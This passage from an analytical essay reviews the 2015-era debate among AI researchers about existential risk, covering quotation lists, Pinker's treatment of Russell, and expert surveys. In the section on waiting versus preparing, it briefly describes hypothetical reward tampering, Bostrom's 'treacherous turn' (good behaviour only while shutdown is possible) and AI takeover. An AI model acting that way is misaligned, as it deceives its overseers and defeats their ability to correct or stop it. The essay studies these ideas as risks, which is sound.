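| Shane Legg | His dissertation and an interview | Accepts | Accepts | Wants preparation in advance |
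| Steve Omohundro | His own paper | Accepts | Implied | Thinks the issues may soon be critical |
| Murray Shanahan | Amazon's description of his book | Accepts | Accepts, in the blurb's words | |
| Marcus Hutter | His own paper | Thinks it may happen this century | Hints at it | |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | A book and a Reddit answer | Accepts | Calls Russell's concerns "reasonable" | |
| Richard Sutton | A conference talk and another author's book | Accepts | Expects loss of control | Wants safeguards, gives no date |
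| Andrew Davison | His own website | Takes it very seriously | Declines to say | Wants public discussion |
| Alan Turing | His own paper | Assumes it for argument's sake | Expects machines to take control | |
| I. J. Good | His own paper | Accepts | | |

Russell's entry is the most solid because it is entirely in his own words. On his website he argued that AI is likely to succeed, that unconstrained success brings "huge risks and huge benefits", and that people should therefore ask what they can do now. He was more specific on edge.org, writing that very capable systems with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems". He expected safety to become central to AI as the field matured, just as containment is central to nuclear fusion research.

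A Pittsburgh newspaper quoted McAllester, a professor in Chicago, as calling self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He was calmer on his own blog, where he wrote that no one can really predict when human-level AI will come and that this uncertainty makes it prudent to think about how to keep such machines friendly. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide a good test bed, leaving time to think about "later more dangerous eras". His view supports the claim that AI could become dangerous but weakens the claim that the work is urgent, because some of it could wait until there were machines to test.

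Alexander's remaining source for McAllester is another academic's blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). It reports a chat between McAllester and the blogger, who had just complained that a newspaper report on the 2008–09 AAAI panel read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Alexander mentions the panel when introducing the post, which could wrongly suggest that McAllester was speaking there. In the chat, McAllester described two milestones, first that people would be able to converse easily with computers and later that a computer would be able to improve itself repeatedly, but the passage Alexander quotes contains no warning.

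Legg, the DeepMind founder, concluded his dissertation by saying that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might "avert disaster" and bring about an age of unequalled prosperity. In the interview he predicted human-level AI by the mid-2020s and said the risks would start to matter in practice after that. His references to "the middle of the next decade" and then to a boom around 2020 suggest he gave the interview in about 2010 or earlier. Legg is also one of the sixteen early signatories in AI Magazine, and he had thought about the danger for years before he signed.

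McAllester and Legg made these statements years before Musk's posts and Bostrom's book, so the publicity of 2014 cannot have prompted their concern. But a remark from 2009 is only indirect evidence of what its author thought in 2015.

Omohundro's quotation comes from a paper in which he argued that almost any advanced AI system would develop certain basic drives. Alexander explains in his own words that some of these drives could be dangerous. Omohundro is more hopeful in the quoted passage, where he says that people must understand the drives to build technology that "enables a positive future for humanity". His think tank worked on this, so he had a professional stake in the subject as well as expertise.

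Schmidhuber, who worked on neural networks in Switzerland, called Russell's concerns reasonable when asked about them directly on Reddit. He then described a possible remedy, the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only if it can prove that the change is good by the standard it started with. If the makers choose a good standard, every later version should keep it. But he immediately added that other people could build Gödel machines with other standards, and that the machines would compete. Some standards would be better suited than others to surviving in the physical universe, so a machine built to be kind might lose.

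Hutter, a professor in Australia, distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If intelligent agents live in a simulated world and the computers running it keep getting faster, an outside observer will see the agents think faster and faster, but none of them need become cleverer. Hutter called this a speed explosion. He said that an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow, though competition among the agents might produce one. He also predicted that the value of an individual life would suddenly drop, "with drastic consequences". The passage reads more like a theorist's description of a strange society than a call to prevent it.

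Davison, a professor of robot vision in London, is the clearest example of a researcher who meets only the first half of the "and/or". He wrote on his website that since 2006 he had taken very seriously the idea that superhuman AI might completely change the world in perhaps twenty to thirty years. He said he would state facts and "not offer much in the way of opinions" on whether that would be good or bad, adding only that he was not in the "super-optimistic camp". He also admitted that he was taking a risk by discussing the idea among respectable scientists, which fits Nilsson's suspicion that a wish for respectability kept researchers quiet about human-level AI.

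For Moravec and Shanahan, Alexander used Amazon's descriptions of their books. A blurb is weak evidence of an author's views because it is written to sell copies and may make the book sound more dramatic than it is. Shanahan's book was not due out until August 2015, so Alexander's readers could not compare the description with the text. According to the blurb, the singularity is "both an existential threat to humanity and an existential opportunity", and people should imagine both outcomes to bring about the better one. Shanahan had sat on the intelligence-explosion panel in San Juan, so he was at least interested in the subject.

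The Turing passage comes from a paper Alexander calls *Can Digital Machines Think?* Turing supposed, "for the sake of argument", that thinking machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, and thought people would be busy trying to match the machines' standards. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not say in the quoted lines whether this would be a catastrophe. The lines from Good describe the intelligence explosion and call the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. They support the possibility claim, but by themselves they sound like good news.

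Turing's and Good's statements help show that the idea began with people who understood computers, which was part of Alexander's point, but they can't show what researchers thought in 2015. Russell and Dafoe's 2016 reply to Etzioni similarly named Turing, Good, Minsky and the mathematician Norbert Wiener among those who had pointed to the risks. All four were dead by then, but Etzioni had been asking living researchers.

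Of the ten people on Alexander's list who were alive in 2015, Russell, McAllester and Legg state the danger plainly in their quotes. A reader who accepts implication, brief agreement or a conditional warning could add Omohundro, Schmidhuber and Sutton, and one who trusts the blurb could add Shanahan. That is a much shorter list than the title suggests, but it is long enough to show that some real experts were worried, which was Alexander's purpose.

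### Surpassed and pleased about it

Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. According to the blurb, he saw intelligent robots as humanity's "evolutionary heirs" and did not find this prospect bleak. They would be "superminds" whose affairs would be as far beyond human concerns as human affairs are beyond those of bacteria.

Moravec predicted a future in which people no longer run the world, and he looked forward to it. Someone who thinks that future would be a catastrophe can fairly cite him as an expert who predicted it, but not as one who was worried about it. Whether it would be a disaster depends on what people value, and a roboticist has no special authority on that.

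Sutton is harder to classify. In his San Juan talk, as Alexander quotes it, he said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes. He said such machines "will not be under our control" and would both compete and cooperate with people. He wanted social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure this worked out well, but he also thought ordinary humans would inevitably "be less important".

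Taken alone, Sutton's remark about control would fit any list of alarmed researchers. But he also warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries", which seems to place part of the danger in trying to dominate the machines. Bostrom and Russell wanted research on how to keep control of a superintelligence, but someone who took Sutton's warning seriously might think some forms of control would make matters worse. Sutton and Russell could both be called concerned and still disagree about the remedy.

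Alexander's other source for Sutton is a book by the American broadcaster Glenn Beck, which reports that Sutton predicts an intelligence explosion near the middle of the century. The report is in Beck's words and doesn't include any view from Sutton about danger.

### Faults that both sides' lists share

A writer who picks names to fit a conclusion can assemble an impressive list for almost any view. Naam gave no rule for choosing his four researchers, and all four were sceptics. His post's title asks what AI researchers think, but the post does not include Russell, who had been warning publicly for a year. Sofge chose more carefully. He said he picked people for their work and not for their published opinions, and there is no reason to doubt him. But two of his four came from the same company, which he considered relevant because Musk had invested in it. Earlier that month, a writer in Popular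 Science had acknowledged that some AI researchers were "extremely concerned" about superintelligence, but none of them appears in Sofge's article.

Alexander was even more selective, since he listed only people who had expressed the view he was looking for. But he said so, and readers could allow for it. Selection did more harm in Naam's post because readers couldn't tell whether the four sceptics were typical or had been hard to find.

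Another fault is to cut something the speaker thought important from a passage. The Popular Science article from which Naam quoted LeCun also reports that LeCun partly defended Musk. LeCun thought that Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was exaggerated, but also that people had misinterpreted it. Naam left this out, though it was relevant to his post, which opened with the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates.

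Alexander did much the same to Sofge, quoting his conclusion that genuine AI researchers were not worried but stopping just before a concession. Sofge goes on to say that these scientists are "at best" pondering the question, that the situation is not binary, and that the difference between panic and caution is "a matter of degree". With those sentences included, he sounds much less dismissive of the whole subject. The cut is especially odd because Alexander later argued for something quite similar.

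He also took a signature out of context. In Legg's entry he wrote that the founders of DeepMind had signed FLI's "petition on AI risks", but the 2015 letter was a request for research. Legg's dissertation shows that he was concerned, but his signature adds little to that evidence.

Lists also tend to pool answers to different questions. Naam's post contains four quotations on four subjects. Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy, Littman dismissed computers that suddenly wake up, and Ng discussed consciousness. LeCun's remark concerned a machine that might reprogram itself and remove its safeguards, but in the quoted words he did not say whether a machine could do this. He commented on the credentials of the people who ask about it, saying that most are not AI researchers or even computer scientists. Naam added that nobody would want to buy a car with opinions about where to drive.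 That is a good reason to expect little demand for sentient cars, but a car without opinions could still pursue a badly chosen goal.

Among the researchers on Alexander's list, Russell feared the end of the species, Davison would not say what he thought of the future he expected, and Moravec welcomed it. Pooling such statements can also make researchers seem to disagree when they don't. Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050, while Ng saw no path to consciousness. Both could be right, since a machine might outperform people at every intellectual task without being conscious. Readers can't learn from either remark how likely a catastrophe is.

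### Russell on the other side's list

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker listed Russell among the AI experts he described as "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatened an existential catastrophe. Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, compared this to calling Darwin a creationist and asked Russell about it by email. Russell replied that he had seen the passage and agreed that it was "an incorrect characterization".

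Torres, who studies existential threats, was hostile to the book, but Pinker confirmed that Russell was on the list. His letter, reprinted in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), defended the choice on the grounds that Russell's article had said "there are reasons for optimism" and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. Pinker saw these as reasons why the fears were "ill-conceived in the first place". He accused those who spread such fears of imagining a powerful machine without obvious safeguards and then announcing that safeguards are necessary. He argued that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, and that even his food processor had a safety guard.

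Pinker's argument, which resembles LeCun's about the missing brakes, may persuade some readers that Russell worries too much, but it doesn't show that Russell agrees with Pinker. Russell's optimism, like Horvitz's, depended on people managing the risks.

Pinker made a better defence of some other quotations that Torres had attacked. Eric Zencey, who had written about the seductive side of apocalyptic thinking, told Torres that the quotation from him was accurate but "taken completely out of context", because he did believe that humanity faced an ecological apocalypse. Pinker answered that he had used the line as an apt saying and had not attributed a position to Zencey. There is nothing dishonest in borrowing a good sentence from someone you disagree with. But this defence doesn't work for Russell, because including him in a list of sceptical experts does attribute a position to him.

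*We're told to fear robots*, Popular Science's extract from the book, quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but simply about building bridges. Pinker took this to support his view that engineers develop AI like any other technology, testing it and adjusting it for safety as they go.

The remark about bridges closely resembles the comparison with nuclear fusion that Alexander had quoted three years earlier as a sign of Russell's concern. In both, Russell said that safety belongs in the field's ordinary work. Alexander's quotation also includes Russell's statement that control and safety "will become central to AI as the field matures", which implies that they were not central yet. The remark about bridges doesn't imply this, so a reader who knew Russell only from Pinker's extract could easily think he believed the problem was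 already being dealt with.

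## The argument that sceptics and worriers already agreed

Alexander worried that his own list would mislead people. Readers might take it as one side's weapon in a fight between "believers" and "skeptics", and that was not his impression of the field. In the second half of his post on Slate Star Codex, he argued that the two sides had little to disagree about. His argument has four premises:

- Human-level AI is not near, and nobody can see an obvious path to it.
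- Nobody should ban AI research.
- The two sides do not differ over when human-level AI will arrive.
- A few capable people should start preliminary work on the problem.

Partly as a joke, he described sceptics and believers as holding the same two views and stating them in opposite order. Both groups, in his account, think that a couple of bright people should probably start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. If he was right, the opposing lists contained people with much the same opinion.

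### How near is "not near"?

Alexander was describing the machines of 2015, and few people on either side would have contradicted him. Ng gave a reason in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*. Translation programs had processed nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

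But people who agreed about the machines of 2015 could disagree enormously about the time remaining, since "not near" could mean anything from ten years to a thousand. Ng thought that dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that with spectacular luck machines would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. Legg, who is on Alexander's list, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, about ten years after Alexander's post.

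### A ban that nobody wanted

The premise about bans was sound in 2015. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who thought fears of an AI takeover were a kind of religion, said in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* that it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. On the worried side, the open letter had asked for more research.

This agreement did not last. In August 2017 the economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that some people thought the danger justified watching and constraining AI research more closely. On FLI's website, a banner above Bensinger's (2015) *What to think about machines that think* now invites readers to join a coalition against "unsafe superintelligence".

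Opposition to a ban was never good evidence about the danger, either. Someone might think AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose a ban because they believe research would move to another country.

### Whether dates divide the two sides

Alexander had reasonable evidence that worried people did not expect AI unusually soon. Bostrom and Muehlhauser gave later dates than the scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had collected published predictions, and Alexander found no general tendency for worried people to give earlier ones. Armstrong's own date was the latest in the table. Two years later, Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that short timelines and high estimates of risk were only modestly correlated.

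Yet sceptics kept citing timelines as their reason for not worrying. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed his replies to critics and the points in dispute. Timelines appear in six of the nine entries for his own replies, including those to Ng, Etzioni and LeCun. He had no obvious motive to exaggerate this disagreement, since he did not expect human-level AI especially soon.

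Two people who expect human-level AI in 2075 can still disagree about whether to start safety work in 2015 or 2060. Alexander's premise fits such people well, but not Ng, who expected human-level AI so late that he needed no other reason to delay safety work.

Brooks cited a study by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, and a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean everyone was guessing. That is a good reason to distrust Legg's date, and equally to distrust Brooks's own estimate that malevolent AI was most likely centuries away.

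### Home insurance

In its version of the argument, the Future of Life Institute said that people should start safety research now as long as nobody can be sure that superhuman AI won't arrive this century. To support a modest amount of this research, they need only think the risk is more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance.

This is an improvement on the insurance comparison in the document attached to the 2015 letter, because it starts from the chance of harm and not from the chance of building a very capable system. But it ignores the possibility that the research will be useless. An insurer pays out when the house burns down, whereas safety research may fail to prevent anything. In terms of expected value, the research is worth its cost *c* only if

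*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that a catastrophe is otherwise coming, *e* is the probability that the research would prevent it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Ng's main objection was that *e* was close to zero, because he did not know how anyone could work productively on something so remote. Nobody buys fire insurance for a house that their descendants may build in two hundred years.

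FLI's best answer is that some safety problems may take decades to solve, so people who wait until a dangerous machine is nearly ready will be too late. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects such a machine within a century. Home insurance is a poor analogy, because a homeowner can buy a policy in an afternoon.

### FLI's account of Ng

FLI also thought the press made the two sides look further apart than they were. Frightening articles with quotations out of context attract more clicks, so people who know each other's views only from the media overestimate how much they disagree. FLI gave the example of Ng, who had compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. Someone who knew only this remark might think he did not care about AI safety, "whereas in fact, he does". FLI said he gave priority to short-term problems because he had longer timelines.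 This contradicts Alexander's premise about dates, although FLI recommends Alexander's post in its reading list.

The interview in Splinter supports FLI's explanation but not its conclusion. Ng did say his reason was that the danger was far off, and he was worried about machines displacing workers. But he called work on the long-term danger "just not productive" and did not ask for even a modest amount of research on it.

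Ng made the remark about Mars repeatedly, so it was not a slip that journalists had exaggerated. He wrote a version of it on Quora, in an answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*. Higginbotham (2016) heard him use it on stage and reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he also admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He was still using it when he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem of lost jobs.

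FLI may have known more about Ng's views than he said publicly, but it gave no source. Ng very probably did care about "AI safety" if the term includes making driverless cars reliable, but his public statements are evidence against FLI's description if it means research on controlling superintelligence. The headlines about the letter show that the press exaggerated the dispute, but Ng is a poor example of that exaggeration.

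### A few people, or a different field

Alexander's best evidence that sceptics wanted some work done came from LeCun and Horvitz. LeCun favoured ethics panels and precautions, and Horvitz thought even a small chance of disaster justified some effort. Other sceptics were less accommodating. Brooks, for example, called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time".

Lanier thought the worry distracted people from a more practical problem. He imagined cheap, 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people, and argued that society would have to control them whether teenagers or an AI had sent them. This is a fair point about drones, but FLI suggested that a superintelligent machine might need only an internet connection, because it could pay or manipulate people to do its work. Controlling one kind of weapon would not give much protection against such a machine.

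Even the sceptics who wanted a few people to work on the problem may have thought that enough already did. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, and Musk had given his $10 million in January.

The worried side wanted much more than a couple of bright people working on the problem. A week after publishing his list, Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that AI risk was as important as curing diseases, detecting asteroids and saving the environment. He complained that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk. But he thought the work mainly lacked able people, not money, and he did not want all of civilisation's resources put into it at once.

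Russell wanted to change what the whole field was trying to do. In his answer to Edge's question for 2015, he wrote that AI researchers had worked hard on machines that maximise a given goal, but had treated the choice of goal as somebody else's responsibility. A machine could therefore be very good at maximising its goal and still make terrible decisions. He suggested that machines could learn human values by observing people. A household robot, for example, might watch its owner make coffee every morning and learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want it itself.

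He called this "a change in the goals of AI", from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. The change would affect the daily work of laboratories like LeCun's and Ng's, and it went far beyond what either man had asked for.

A 2016 survey that Alexander discussed on Slate Star Codex shows how little the shared position required. Asked about a version of Russell's argument, 63% of the researchers said that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. All of them could still have agreed that a few people should work on it.

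### Waiting or preparing

Alexander did name one serious disagreement, about how soon people needed to act. Some thought they could deal with the problem when they came to it. Others feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in days or months and leaves no time to prepare. He would have liked more evidence that most AI researchers with opinions understood this second possibility. If many did not, they had not really taken a side.

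Ng's case for waiting depended on superhuman AI being far off, but another case for waiting did not. When Alexander summarised the argument for concern, many of his readers accepted that superhuman AI would come eventually and that human survival would depend on its goals, but saw no point in working on the problem yet. One analogy in the discussion was that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box.

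Hanson made a fuller case for waiting on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that firms and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. The people who build such systems also have reasons not to lose control of them. He expected the same of AI, and asked why everyone else should not mostly wait until they knew what the machines were like.

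His main exception was a sudden local jump, which he called "foom", in which one small team's system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours or months. He wrote that believing in this means believing that one small system will outpace everyone else, including all the other AI teams, and not just that machines will soon be much smarter than people or that a world full of them will progress very fast. He thought foom much less likely than Yudkowsky did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he still thought it was the wrong time for a large effort, because people would know more later and could spend the resources on something else in the meantime.

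Alexander answered the case for waiting by arguing that some problems don't depend on the details of future machines. For a system that learns by maximising a reward, the easiest way to succeed may be to tamper with the reward. If told to cure cancer, it might change its own record of how much cancer it had cured to the highest number it could store, then seize more computers to store a higher one. Researchers could study this problem in 2015 without knowing how anyone would build such a machine.

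He also doubted that experiments on weaker machines would reveal the danger, because of what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". A machine meant to cure cancer does best by developing medicines as long as people can switch it off, because people will support that. Once nobody can stop it, killing everyone might be a quicker way to eliminate the disease, so years of good behaviour would not show what it would do next.

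But this argument also depends partly on the speed of progress. An unstoppable machine is much less likely if other machines of similar ability can oppose it. Alexander more or less granted this in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). If progress were slow, he wrote, there would probably be many AIs at about the same level, which people could adjust until they cooperated, and the main worry would be who controlled them. He and Hanson therefore agreed that a great deal depended on whether there was a sudden jump, but disagreed about how likely one was.

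To argue for preparation, Russell, Hawking and their co-authors had compared superintelligence to an alien civilisation that announces it will arrive in a few decades. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes their point that people would not simply reply, "OK, call us when you get here". The comparison is persuasive for anyone who already expects superintelligence within decades, but Ng would have objected that there had been no such warning.

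In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander has since estimated how long it will take to get from AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly outclasses the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 50% chance that it will take less than four years and a 25% chance that it will take less than one. Four years is much longer than a hard takeoff, but far shorter than the many decades of a gradual one. Whether that would be enough time for the safety work depends on how much of it has to wait until people have nearly human-level machines to study.

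### The price of a weak agreement

More people can support a less demanding position, but their support shows less about how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a sceptic puts the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion and thinks that two researchers, costing $200,000, would have a one in a thousand chance of preventing it. Going by expected value, the sceptic should support them if the probability of catastrophe is above one in 500,000. A $10 billion programme with a one in a hundred chance of success would be worth supporting only if the probability of catastrophe were above one in a hundred.

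These figures are invented, but someone who supports the two researchers and opposes the large programme could put the danger anywhere between the two probabilities. Russell might think the danger thousands of times greater than this sceptic does, and Alexander's premise would still be true of both. The premise shows, at most, that both accept a very weak form of the danger claim.

Alexander could fairly reply that even this was new. In 2009 a subgroup of the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public. By 2015 even LeCun, whom Alexander considered probably the most vocal sceptic, was saying that people should think about the danger and design precautions. Alexander was answering the charge that only outsiders took the subject seriously, and he could refute it without showing that LeCun was frightened. Similarly, a young researcher deciding whether to apply for one of FLI's new grants needed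 LeCun only to consider the work respectable.

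## What surveys of the same years add to the lists

Alexander's list included ten living researchers. Ten names would be nearly everyone in a field of twelve, but a tiny fringe in a field of ten thousand. Neither Alexander nor Naam counted the researchers he picked his names from, so neither list shows what proportion of the field its names represent.

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a page of results from a survey she helped to run, Grace wrote that it was hard to tell from collections of quotations whether one was hearing "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg".

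Unlike a list of names, a survey can show what share of the researchers who answered were concerned. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

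### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups, asking respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each respondent then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probabilities.

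| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
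| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom report in their summary that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in three. That figure covers the whole sample, but 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended Oxford conferences on general AI that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors surveyed are much closer to what critics in 2015 meant by real AI researchers. They put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in five, and of an existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 18% for the whole sample.

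An average of 8% doesn't show how many of the 29 were worried. Two people certain of catastrophe and 27 who put it at about 1% would produce the same average. More usefully, Russell and Dafoe report that more than half of the most-cited respondents put the two bad outcomes together at 15% or more. That means at least fifteen eminent researchers, more than are on Alexander's whole list, though some may have been thinking of harms well short of catastrophe.

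The same group thought the sudden jump that Alexander and Hanson argued about was unlikely. Its median estimate was a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within thirty years. The people from the general AI conferences put the chance within thirty years at 90%.

Seventy-one of the hundred most-cited authors did not reply, and the invitation may have put off sceptics in particular. It named the forthcoming book in which Bostrom would use the results, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many others declined for the same reasons, the survey overstates both the expectation and the fear of human-level AI.

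Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by picking 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressing them by email to answer. Three did, and the two who were among the most-cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues, the opposite of what Dreyfus's refusal would suggest. But three people are far too few to settle this, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their predicted dates, not their views of the danger.

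### Etzioni asks for a date

Etzioni objected that Bostrom's main evidence on the arrival of human-level AI came from surveys of this kind, so he ran his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of its Fellows one anonymous question on his behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied (41%):

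- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
- Never: 25%

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5% of the replies fell beyond that horizon, he concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. According to the subtitle of his article, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

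Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni, unlike Bostrom, had not asked about a threat. They also thought Etzioni's result was predictable, because more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, and superintelligence would come later. The two surveys gave consistent dates, and Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years", saw no conflict between that answer and his fears.

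They added that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline would also overstate the result, because a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable. But the 75% of responding Fellows who gave a date did accept that superintelligence is possible.

In his response, Etzioni said that scientists should judge statements about risk by data and that his article had offered "unique data". He did not explain how the date when Fellows expected superintelligence could show that there was no threat. He could have defended a narrower conclusion, since no Fellow expected superintelligence within ten years, which has some bearing on urgency. But someone who expected it in 2045 would have ticked the same box as someone who expected it in the year 4000. The person expecting it in 2045 might want safety work to begin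 at once, while the other could reasonably leave it to later generations.

Twenty of the 193 Fellows asked said "never", and 113 did not answer. The share of all 193 who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 113 would have said it, to 69%, if all of them would have. The true figure is unlikely to be near either limit, but it is hard to guess whether it is above or below the 25% found among those who answered. The question named Bostrom, which gave both his critics and his admirers a reason to reply.

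The share who say "never" also depends heavily on the question and on who answers it. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 50 of 123 participants (41%) said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 7 of 170 (4%) said that the chance of machines that could do most human jobs would never reach 50%. A writer could therefore find a survey to support saying either that experts dismiss human-level AI or that they accept it.

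### Russell's argument put to the field

A survey that did ask about danger had already closed when Etzioni published his article in September 2016. Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues ran it that May and June and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading meetings on machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions.

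One set of questions began with a passage by Russell, which AI Impacts reprints. It includes the argument about forgotten variables that Muehlhauser had used to answer LeCun, and Russell compares the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell also writes that the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". This excludes the conscious machines that Ng and Littman had dismissed in Naam's post, so respondents were at least judging the same argument.

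The researchers then asked whether Russell had identified an important problem. Of those who answered, 11% said the problem was not real and 19% thought it real but unimportant. Another 31% considered it moderately important, 34% considered it very important, and 5% ranked it among the field's most important problems.

In 2016, 70% of respondents thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but far fewer agreed with him that the field should be reorganised around it. Only 5% put the problem in the top rank, and about 8% thought that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

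These proportions help explain why both sides could so easily compile a list. If the respondents were typical, about 80 of the 1,634 authors would have put Russell's problem among the most important in the field, enough for eight lists of ten names. About 490 would have called it unimportant or not a real problem, enough for more than a hundred lists as long as Naam's.

A respondent could agree that Russell's problem is important without fully accepting the danger claim. In the passage, Russell writes only that the outcome "may be highly undesirable", and he gives neither a probability nor a date. Weber, the invented tester of driverless cars, might call the problem moderately important because she has seen software pursue a badly chosen goal. The passage also carried Russell's name, and some respondents had probably learned the subject from his textbook.

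A separate question bears more directly on the claim of danger. Respondents gave probabilities for the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, on the assumption that such machines would some day exist. The median was 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, and 20% for an "extremely good" one. So at least half of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more.

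Five percent is also the figure that worried Costa, the other invented researcher, who nevertheless thought safety work done today would be wasted. Most respondents likewise thought work on Russell's problem was, for now, less valuable than other work. The survey had no question about how high a probability would be too high to ignore, so some who gave 5% may have been less troubled by it than Costa.

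In Slate Star Codex, Alexander found the combination of answers puzzling. By his account, about 50% of the experts gave at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's argument. He multiplied the three figures and estimated that 14% believed AI might be soon, superintelligent and hostile, yet only 5% ranked the problem among the field's most important. He wondered whether researchers granted the premises but avoided the conclusion because acting on it would take a lot of work and make them look weird.

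His multiplication is valid only if the three opinions are independent, and he admitted he did not have the individual answers to check. He also counted everyone who called the problem "moderately important" as expecting hostile machines, which is more than they said. Costa's reason for waiting would explain the pattern even if nobody feared looking weird. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no question about why people thought the work less valuable.

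Alexander also found that the survey closely matched the answers of the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He compared the 2016 median of 5% with that group's average of 8%, but the 2016 average was 9%, so the two groups agree even more closely than his figures suggest. The agreement is reassuring because one team recruited from a citation ranking and the other from conference papers.

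### Who ignored the 2016 invitation

Grace and her colleagues took more care over non-response than Müller and Bostrom or Etzioni had. Their invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals, and they paid people to complete it. They also looked up public information about respondents and a random sample of non-respondents. Respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for non-respondents.

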